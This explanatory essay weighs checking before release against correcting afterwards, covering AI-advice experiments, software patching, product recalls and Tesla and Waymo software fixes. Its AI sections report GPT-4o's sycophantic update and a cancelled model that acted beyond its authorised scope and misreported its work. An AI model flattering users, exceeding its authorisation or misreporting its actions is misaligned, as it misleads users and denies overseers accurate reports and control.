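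Even well-paid supervisors have limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review becomes a formality once checking every item properly would take more time than is available. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours examiners get for each application. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners were still responsible for their decisions but had less time to make them.

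### Experiments with money at stake

Researchers have long studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people did this less when they were accountable for accuracy. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people who received AI advice on solving mazes weighed the effort of checking it against the stakes. Newer experiments with language models give a better idea of how much financial incentives affect checking.

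In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could get advice from an AI system. The researchers had picked questions that the system almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

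In one of these experiments, which had 843 participants, those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payments at every question. Among people with access to AI, the payments cut requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. People without AI got about 27% right, with or without money at stake. The payments also led AI users to decline 8% of questions, up from 2%, but people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%.

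The stakes therefore changed behaviour but did not come close to removing the effect of the advice. In another of the experiments, people with AI advice rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 without payments and 74 with them, a difference that was not significant. The money apparently made some people more careful without making them doubt their answers, which would help explain its limited effect. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, so some participants may have trusted their own memory more instead of checking the advice.

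Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In one experiment, they gave 450 participants reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer and an AI assistant that was right on some problems and wrong on others. In one group, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong rejected its answer 20.0% of the time. Another group, who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers. This group also accepted more of the assistant's right answers, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

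The feedback probably caused part of this effect, so the result is weaker evidence for incentives than it looks. Feedback showed people that the assistant made mistakes, which raises their estimate of how often it is wrong, while the money raised the cost of an error. Shaw and Nave changed both together, so their study can't show how much each contributed. Even with both, people who consulted the assistant followed more than half of its wrong answers.

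*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that offering a bonus for accuracy did not make people who rated answers with AI assistance more accurate overall. They relied on the AI just as much when it was wrong, although the bonus seemed to help on harder examples.

An employer could also reward people for doing the work themselves. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) show that even a person who knows exactly how accurate they and the AI are will accept the AI's answer unless their own accuracy is higher by more than the cost of the effort divided by the stakes. If thinking takes a penny's worth of effort and a correct answer pays 6 pence, they should defer to the AI even when they are up to 17 percentage points more accurate. This gap shrinks when the stakes are higher or the work is less tedious.

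In the experiment that followed, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's label or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for each correct answer they had worked out themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, with a 6 pence bonus available only on images where the AI had low confidence.

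| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image greatly reduced reliance on the AI and made the results slightly worse. Some participants chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the label the AI had already shown them. Holstein and colleagues counted these matching answers as gaming, which overstates how much gaming occurred, because an honest person will also agree with the AI when it is right. But some participants openly said they copied the AI's label to get the bonus. The targeted bonus improved accuracy where human effort was most useful, though people completed fewer images. An employer who pays for visible checking on every draft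 should expect some people to appear to check without actually doing so.

These experiments support the view that personal stakes affect how people use AI output, but the sums were small, and people might care more about a career or a client's money. None of the experiments let participants fix a wrong answer afterwards or made someone else bear its consequences. The puzzle experiments varied how easily people could take back a move, but the players were not checking a machine's work. The effect of easy correction on checking AI output therefore still has to be inferred from the effect of stakes.

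### Warnings and easier checks

Many AI advisers, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant, belong to an organisation. Their users want to change a booking or understand a symptom, and are not thinking about whether the software might invent an answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on what these users do when an answer is wrong. They distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can doubt an answer and use it anyway. Of the 18 studies they compare, nearly all measured reliance but only six examined checking, so much of what researchers say about checking is a guess based on people's final decisions.

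General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people find errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete.

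A warning may not shift responsibility for an error to the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. That decision places liability on the party that can check an answer against its own policies before thousands of customers see it. Judges have likewise held lawyers responsible for invented citations in their filings.

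If users remain responsible for checking, the check may have to be very cheap. In case (c), a user who faces no threat of a sanction would spend at most $4.50 on a check, or 45 cents if they believe errors are ten times rarer than they really are. Forty-five cents' worth of time is enough to click on a link and read the passage it opens, but not to search for the source.

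## Software sold first and patched later

Software companies chose between checking and correcting long before AI. A company can delay a program until its programmers have found most of the bugs, or sell it early and fix it later with a patch, a small update that customers install over the internet. The decision applies to all its customers at once, so the best choice depends on how many there are.

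### Why a larger market favours early release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; revised 2006) presents a mathematical model of the choice to release software early and patch it later. Writing a patch takes the same work whether ten people need it or ten million, and sending out another copy costs almost nothing. In a larger market, more people benefit from getting the program sooner, but the patch costs no more.

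Suppose a company can sell a program now and patch its bugs in three months, or spend those three months fixing the bugs first. Selling now gives each customer three extra months of use, worth $5, but the bugs cost each customer $2 during that time. Fixing the bugs after release costs the company $60,000 more than fixing them beforehand, however many copies it sells. Early release has a net benefit of $3 per customer, so it is worthwhile if there are more than 20,000 customers.

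A company that makes washing machines has to repair each one separately. If selling early brings in an extra $3 per customer, the company loses $1 on each customer when a repair costs $4 and gains $2 when it costs $1. The number of customers doesn't affect whether selling early is profitable. It starts to matter for products such as cars once their makers can repair them by software update. In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist with comparable costs releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in fixing it afterwards.

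Arora and colleagues also found that patching and early release reinforce each other. A company that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market earlier. So in theory, critics are right that easy correction leads to less checking before release, but the model's second result suggests that this doesn't leave people worse off.

### When a monopolist tests too much

In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This follows from the effect of market size. The monopolist charges a high price, which keeps some people from buying, so it has fewer customers and less reason to release early.

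In the example, suppose 30,000 people would benefit from the program, but the company earns most by charging a price that only 15,000 will pay. Early release would gain $45,000 for those customers and cost $60,000, so the company waits. If all 30,000 people could have the program, early release would gain $90,000 and would be better than waiting. Testing less would not help as long as the price stays high, because early release costs more than it gains with only 15,000 customers.

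The company in this example takes account of the $2 that the bugs cost each customer, because its customers know about the bugs and pay $2 less. Customers often don't know about bugs when they buy software. The table shows how the example changes when the company's revenue doesn't reflect all the harm.

| Situation | Company's gain per customer from early release | Company releases early above | Everyone's gain per customer |
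|---|---|---|---|
| Customers know about the bugs and pay less | $3 | 20,000 customers | $3 |
| Customers don't know about the bugs | $5 | 12,000 customers | $3 |
| Customers know, but the bugs also cost strangers $4 per copy | $3 | 20,000 customers | –$1 |
| Customers don't know, and three quarters never install the patch, losing another $5 each | $5 | 12,000 customers | –$0.75 |

These gains do not include the $60,000. In the second row, a company with 15,000 customers releases early and makes $15,000 more than if it had waited, while its customers lose $30,000. The monopolist now tests too little instead of too much, only because its customers can't see the bugs. In the last two rows, early release is harmful at any market size, and the total harm grows with the market.

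Competition also leads to earlier releases. When Arora and colleagues added a second company to the model, the company whose product was worth more to customers always released it earlier than a monopolist would. The product had more bugs at first, but customers could use it sooner and got better support afterwards. They benefit from this only if the later support repairs the harm.

Programmers often justify early testing by saying that a bug takes more work to fix the longer it stays in the program. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found no evidence of this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. If they are right, a company saves little of its own programmers' time by catching bugs early. The main reason to check early is then the harm bugs do to customers and other people, which a company will overlook if it considers only its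 own repair costs.

### Customers who never install the patch

A patch protects only those who install it. In *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (2023), Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein followed more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018. All of them ran their websites on Apache, a free program whose volunteer developers publish a list of the security flaws each update fixes. The Internet Archive, which regularly saves copies of websites, had recorded which version each site was running.

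About 76% of the organisations with severe flaws had not installed the fix six months after its release. The updates were free, so price cannot explain the delay. Organisations also did not install an update any faster after news that it fixed a severe flaw. Those with technically complex websites were slower to update and those that used cloud hosting were faster, but most of the variation came from lasting differences between organisations, which the researchers could not observe.

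A delay in installing a patch can hurt people who had no say in it. In 2017, hackers exposed the private information of more than 143 million people by breaking into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw that could have been patched two months earlier. The same year, Britain's National Health Service had to cancel thousands of operations because of an attack that came more than a month after a fix was released.

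Patches can also be incomplete. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, studied open-source security flaws that needed several patches. An organisation that installs only the first patch may wrongly believe it is safe.

Publishing software flaws can make companies patch them faster. In 2010, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor would otherwise take an average of 60 days, the average would fall to about 24 days. Disclosure works somewhat like a sanction, because customers and journalists start asking about a flaw the vendor could previously ignore.

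However, disclosure also informs attackers. Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to write a patch and a customer takes another 180 to install it. If the vendor announces the flaw only when the patch is ready, attackers have 180 days to use the published information. If someone publishes the flaw at once and the vendor therefore finishes the patch in 24 days, attackers have 204 days. But the customer's software is then flawed for 204 days in total instead of 240, which helps because some attackers may have found the flaw on their own. Disclosure is therefore most useful when customers install patches quickly. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues suggest that because most organisations are so inattentive, it may be better to release updates with less information about the flaws they fix.

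Vendors could also use pricing to get more customers to patch. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* models a vendor that charges more to customers who want to choose when to install updates and gives a discount to those who accept automatic ones. In the model, far fewer customers leave their software unpatched, and the vendor earns more. Society does not always gain, though, because the pricing can also drive some customers away from the product.

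### Software that the vendor runs

Many companies now run their software on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, instead of sending them a program to install. This is called software as a service, and most people use AI models this way. The vendor can replace the software overnight without relying on customers to install the new version.

The vendor also bears more of the cost of defects, because it has to deal with crashes and failures on its own machines. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) used a model to show that a vendor that runs the software does best by releasing it earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them than a vendor whose customers run it themselves. It also makes a larger profit, despite its higher defect costs. This result contradicts the logic of the sanctions in the worked example, which implies that bearing more of the cost should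 make the vendor more careful.

One possible explanation is that customers will pay more for software if the vendor handles its failures. The higher price then covers what the vendor spends on defects, and the vendor also gains from releasing earlier. Whatever the reason, a law that makes vendors bear more of the cost of defects may not lead them to release software later.

A larger number of defects also doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor is careless. In the same model, the number left after patching is higher than in software that customers run, but it may still be lower than is efficient for society. Fixing the remaining defects would cost money, and some of them bother hardly anyone.

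The sell-first, patch-later model only partly fits hosted AI models. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug without changing anything else, but changing how an AI model behaves usually means training it further, which can affect its other behaviour. A vendor can quickly restore the previous model, but working out what went wrong with the new one may take much longer.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

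In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, showing both the speed and the limits of this kind of correction. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

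OpenAI did check the model before releasing it. It tested the model with sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experts inside the company also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests mainly checked whether the model might help malicious users, but also covered its answers about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

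The update generally did well on the test questions, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. It tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests mostly to track progress rather than to block a release.

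A few experts had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

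In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the experts' doubts. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that account as thin, but he praised the second one and compared it to a good report on a software outage (Willison, 2025).

The episode is weak evidence of moral hazard. OpenAI ran several kinds of tests, and neither account mentions the ease of withdrawing the update as a reason for releasing it. The tests were bad at catching sycophancy, so d, the share of errors that a check catches in the break-even rule, was low. The trial with users was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. For the same reason, complaints are an unreliable way to find such an error after release.

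OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but that could not give someone back a job they had quit because ChatGPT praised the idea. Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, so if the update led one in 100,000 of them into a serious mistake, that would be 5,000 people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) took up the case after a newspaper article about people a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", but such stories can't show how much harm came from a few days of one update.

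OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat deception, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and user ratings looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early and to announce even small updates. It had released this one without much explanation because it expected the effect to be subtle. This gives some support to the view that correction can teach people to be more careful. But OpenAI made these promises only after the harm had occurred, and a company's promise is weaker than a rule that someone else enforces.

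### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, confirming on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra out earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without*).

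Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

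These faults are harder to correct after release than flattery, because the model was meant to do complex tasks without human help. OpenAI could have replaced GPT-6.1 Astra as quickly as it replaced the flattering update, but that would not have reversed any action the model had taken without the user's authorisation. If the model also misreported what it did, the user might never find out that there was something to undo. Both problems are good reasons to check more before release.

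The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to stop a release, but it does not prove that the company had learned from its earlier mistake. AI companies were under much more scrutiny by then. An OpenAI model had accessed the database of Australia's health system, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. A bad release would probably have harmed OpenAI more in 2026 than in 2025, and that alone could explain why it was more cautious.

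A company can withdraw a model only if it has kept control of it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. These developers can later publish a better version, but they can't delete the copies other people have made. Someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose may prefer the faulty version and keep it. Most of the Apache organisations were slow to remove the flaws in their software even though they had no reason to want them.

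Verification before release is therefore worth much more for published weights than for a hosted model with the same faults, but competition may not allow more time for it. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes*, Bishop (2026) reports that a team at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went from an idea for an open-source AI model to a published model in less than a week. That left little time to discover problems that appear only after long use, although the speed does not show how well the team tested the model.

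### AI-written code and failed releases

Programmers who use AI to write code face the same choice, and many companies record how often they have to repair a release. DORA, a research programme at Google, measures this in two ways. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate repair, usually by restoring the previous version or rushing out a fix. The rework rate is the share of releases that are unplanned and happen because something has broken.

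DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Those who used AI more reported that their teams released more changes, but also that more releases went wrong. A year earlier, DORA had linked AI use to worse results on both counts. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed had improved while failures had not, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

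RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's survey estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more failures, but also better performance by their organisation. This does not show that programmers check less because they can easily undo a release. AI-written code may contain more errors, or teams may be releasing more code than their usual tests can handle. Some of the failures may be worth accepting for the organisation, but the survey did not include the people who use its software.

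*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) summarises more recent figures from DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI. According to the report, incidents per pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) rose by 242%, and incidents per month rose by nearly 60%. The two figures can't describe the same teams. If they did, the monthly number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but the report links AI to more coding work.

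The report's financial model assumes, more modestly, that the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6%. Even that can mean many more failures when the number of releases grows. A team that makes 100 releases a month at the old rate has 5 failures. If AI lets it make 200 releases at the new rate, it has 12, more than twice as many. But the team also has 188 successful releases instead of 95, so it is likely to see the change as a success.

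For some teams, checking is holding releases back. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), which draws on more than 28 million automated runs that build and test code, found that teams were writing far more code but fewer changes were reaching users. Most teams were struggling to test changes and recover from failures. CircleCI sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious. Still, its data count against the idea that programmers simply release everything and fix it later. They also suggest that correction takes more work than people assume when they skip a check.

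Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, warns against blaming every large outage on AI-written code. The AWS disruption of October 2025, Hall points out, came from a fault in automated software that manages internet addresses, not from code written by AI. Microsoft likewise said that AI agents played no part in the failure of its Outlook and Teams services in November 2026.

Microsoft's outage shows that a correction can cause a new failure. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the company's initial report. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers that stand in front of its online services, and the fix contained a bug. The bug had no effect for more than three months, until a certain kind of load made the servers lock up. Because patches can introduce bugs, a company that relies on patching instead of checking beforehand still has to check its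 patches.

An employer could respond by requiring a senior programmer to approve every change made with AI. Amazon took a different approach when it revised its guideline for software engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, explains that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses. Judging engineers by outcomes gives them a reason to check their work if managers count failures as well as releases and can trace a failure to the change that caused it, which can take months with a bug like Microsoft's.

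A rule limited to AI-assisted changes would also cover almost all changes. In DORA's survey, 95% of respondents relied on AI, though Google's announcement, *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025), gives the figure as 90%. Senior programmers would have to read nearly all of a company's code, and their approval could become a formality, as Naito found with overworked patent examiners. They could do more good by concentrating, as with agents' actions, on changes that the company cannot roll back, such as one that deletes customers' data.

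## Product recalls, from cars to medical AI

A product recall is a correction that follows a legal procedure. The company tells a regulator and its customers about a fault, then repairs the product, replaces it or buys it back. Economists who study recalls have asked how the law affects both checking before sale and correcting afterwards. If a company has to pay for more of the harm its products cause, it might test them more before sale, or it might just recall more of them.

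### Why more liability can mean less testing

*Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2012) models a firm that can invest before sale to make a fault less likely, and can pay for a remedy such as a recall if it learns after sale that the product is faulty. The law determines how much of the customers' losses the firm must cover.

Greater liability gives a firm more reason to recall a faulty product, but it has two opposite effects on how much the firm invests in safety before sale. Customers are more willing to buy a product if the maker will pay for the harm or repair the fault, so the firm sells more units, all of which benefit from the same spending on safety. Chen and Hua call this the output effect. But a firm that will repair more faults later gains less from preventing them, which is the substitution effect. If the output effect is stronger at low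 levels of liability and the substitution effect is stronger at high levels, safety investment first rises and then falls as liability grows.

A simpler example than Chen and Hua's model shows the same pattern. Suppose each device a company sells has a 6% chance of a fault that does $1,000 of harm. Testing before sale costs $420,000 in total and cuts the chance to 2%. When a device turns out to be faulty, the company can do nothing, pay $100 for a quick repair that halves the harm, or pay $500 for a complete repair that prevents it.

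Customers know the risks. The most eager customers would pay $60 for a device that never failed. The full cost to a customer is the price plus the harm they expect to bear themselves, and the company loses 1,000 customers for every dollar this cost rises. The device costs nothing to make, and the company sets the most profitable price.

| Share of the harm the company pays | What it does about a fault | Total cost of each fault | Customers without testing | Customers with testing | What testing adds to profit, before its cost |
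|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $400,000 |
| Half | Quick repair | $600 | 12,000 | 24,000 | $432,000 |
| All | Complete repair | $500 | 15,000 | 25,000 | $400,000 |

The company tests only when it pays for half the harm, because testing doesn't earn back its $420,000 cost otherwise. With no liability, too few people would buy even a tested device. With full liability, complete repairs make each fault less costly, so testing saves less, and the extra customers don't make up the difference.

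The company still prefers full liability, which brings it a profit of $225,000, compared with $156,000 when it pays half. Full liability makes complete repairs worthwhile for the company, and customers will pay for a device they can count on it to repair. But customers do better under half liability, because the company then sells more devices at a lower overall cost to them. Their gain, the value they get beyond what the device costs them, is $288,000 under half liability and $112,500 under full liability. The company's profit and customers' gain together total $444,000 under half liability and $337,500 under full liability.

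Chen and Hua reach the same general conclusions, that the firm prefers full liability and that customers can be better off with partial liability. *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2010), a working version of the paper, finds that full liability tends to be best for society as a whole when customers could lose a great deal from a faulty product, and that partial liability can be better when they could lose less.

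In the example, the case for partial liability depends on customers knowing the risk. If they ignored it completely, testing would add nothing to profit under no liability, $322,000 under half liability and $400,000 under full liability, so each increase in liability would strengthen the incentive to test. Harm to strangers has a similar effect, since it doesn't lower what customers will pay. Partial liability is therefore poorly suited to an AI product whose users can't judge its error rate, or one that mainly endangers people who never bought it.

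### Recalls that come late or go unanswered

Less investment before sale can be good if correction works well enough. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) considers a manufacturer that discovers how dangerous its product is only after selling it. The manufacturer can then warn its customers or offer to buy the product back, and customers who get little use from it should give it up.

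Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Spier finds that the manufacturer then offers too little to buy products back, so too few are returned. Suppose a product will cause each customer $100 of harm on average. The manufacturer would save money by buying it back for anything under $100, but may offer only $60 because many customers will accept that. A customer who values the product at $80 will keep it, even though its expected harm exceeds that value.

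Another rule makes the manufacturer liable only if it fails to give a warning that was worth its cost. In Spier's model, this rule leads to the best outcome but the least investment in safety before sale. Strict liability falls in between on both, and no liability leads to the most investment and the worst outcome. Customers who know they won't be warned pay extra for a safer design, whereas a warning lets customers avoid the harm later. Replacing some of the early investment with later warnings is efficient in this model, so a fall in checking is not by itself evidence of a problem. The result assumes that customers can easily observe the manufacturer's investment in safety. It also requires a court to know the risks, the nature of demand and the cost of reaching customers, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions".

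Companies can struggle to reach customers during a recall. In 2000, the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that some of its small gas grills might leak propane. It used credit card records to contact nearly 1,000 buyers and offered them a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate. Customers returned all but two grills. BernzOMatic recalled a gas heater in 1987, after almost forty people died from its carbon monoxide. The company offered $250 for heaters that had sold for $35, yet more than 7,000 of the 40,000 stayed in people's homes. Spier cites an estimate that owners never get about a third of recalled vehicles repaired.

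The law also has to decide who pays when a customer ignores a recall and is then hurt. Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, compares three rules. If the firm stays fully liable, it gains less from a recall, so it may issue too few recalls or pay customers too little for the trouble of returning the product. If a recall ends the firm's liability, more customers return the product, but each return costs the firm money, so it may be less willing to announce a recall. The third rule is a compromise that reduces the firm's liability without ending it. Hua finds that ending liability may or may not lead to more recalls, so the best rule depends on how customers respond.

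A recall can also create liability for harm that has already happened. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that the public treats a recall as a confession. Someone who had a heart attack may not suspect a painkiller until its maker withdraws it. Nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before its recall, even though the label already carried a warning. Within a year of the recall, there were close to 15,000 lawsuits.

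Suppose selling a product for another year would lead to $10 million in claims. A recall would prevent those claims but prompt $30 million in claims over past injuries that nobody would otherwise have connected to the product. The company then has a financial reason to keep selling. Heavier liability after a recall strengthens that reason, as does each month of delay, because more people have used the product by then. The company also has less reason to study the risk, since it would rather not act on what it might find. Ben-Shahar proposes reducing the liability of companies that recall, perhaps significantly. But a company that expects this reduction has less to fear from releasing a faulty product, though Ben-Shahar's argument concerns products that seemed safe when they went on sale.

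### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Software updates could solve the problem of unanswered recalls, because a car can download one without a trip to a garage. Tesla tried this in December 2023, when it recalled nearly every car with Autopilot that it had sold in the United States. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated driver misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. It found at least 13 crashes involving deaths, and many more involving serious injuries, in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. Tesla then filed a recall covering an estimated 2,031,220 vehicles and stated that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's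 findings but would add more warnings.

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA listed in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, so that a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control and notices the car slowing down
- stricter demands on the driver's attention when approaching traffic lights and similar controls away from highways
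- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two of the models.

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had delivered the update to 1,821,966 vehicles, or 90%, by its first report in May 2024, and to 2,007,492, or 99%, by the end of 2025. A typical recall leaves far more cars unrepaired.

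It is less clear whether the update made Autopilot safe. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall and opened a new one into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated vehicles and no injuries. Nine cars hit something or someone in front of them, six lost control on slippery roads, and five crashed after the driver unintentionally overrode the steering. The original investigation had identified all three kinds of crash.

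Twenty crashes among some two million cars do not show that the update failed, because drivers might have had more crashes without it. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the update. NHTSA's laboratory test gave stronger evidence that the update failed. With the camera covered, testers found no difference between updated and older cars in when the driver warnings began.

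The one-pull option was switched off by default in cars that received it by update. The owner had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and a driver could switch it off again while driving, so installing the update didn't guarantee that the car used all of the remedy.

Tesla also released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes in which cars skid on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla beforehand, and it asked why the recall did not include the fixes. A company that can change its cars at any time has some choice over which changes to call a recall, and only a recall brings public reports on how many vehicles have received the fix.

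A correction's value depends on how many products it reaches and how much of the risk it removes from each. If all cars are equally dangerous, an ordinary recall that fully repairs two thirds of them removes 67% of the total risk, while a software recall that reaches 99% of them but removes only half the risk in each removes just under 50%. Completion figures like Tesla's measure only how many cars the correction reaches.

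### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns the vehicles, so it doesn't have to rely on customers to bring them in for a recall. American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on too early.

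NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, after a news report that one of its cars had driven around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. The fault could exist without injuring anyone, and it could easily have gone unreported if there had been no witnesses or cameras.

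The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when students were arriving or leaving, until it could show that its cars would obey the law. Waymo believed that a software update on 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

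Waymo had already updated all 3,067 affected vehicles when it filed the recall on 10 December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). On paper, this was a perfect correction, completed more than three weeks before the filing.

Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Others followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is looking for the cause and lists both Waymo and the school district as parties to the investigation.

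On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said every vehicle had the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total number of incidents is not public, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

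Without that total, we can't tell how much the update helped. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from nearly seven to three. If the cars also drove more miles after the fix, or schools watched them more closely, the update could have helped even more than that drop shows. But Waymo's recall report implied a complete repair, and an update that only makes such incidents rarer falls short of that.

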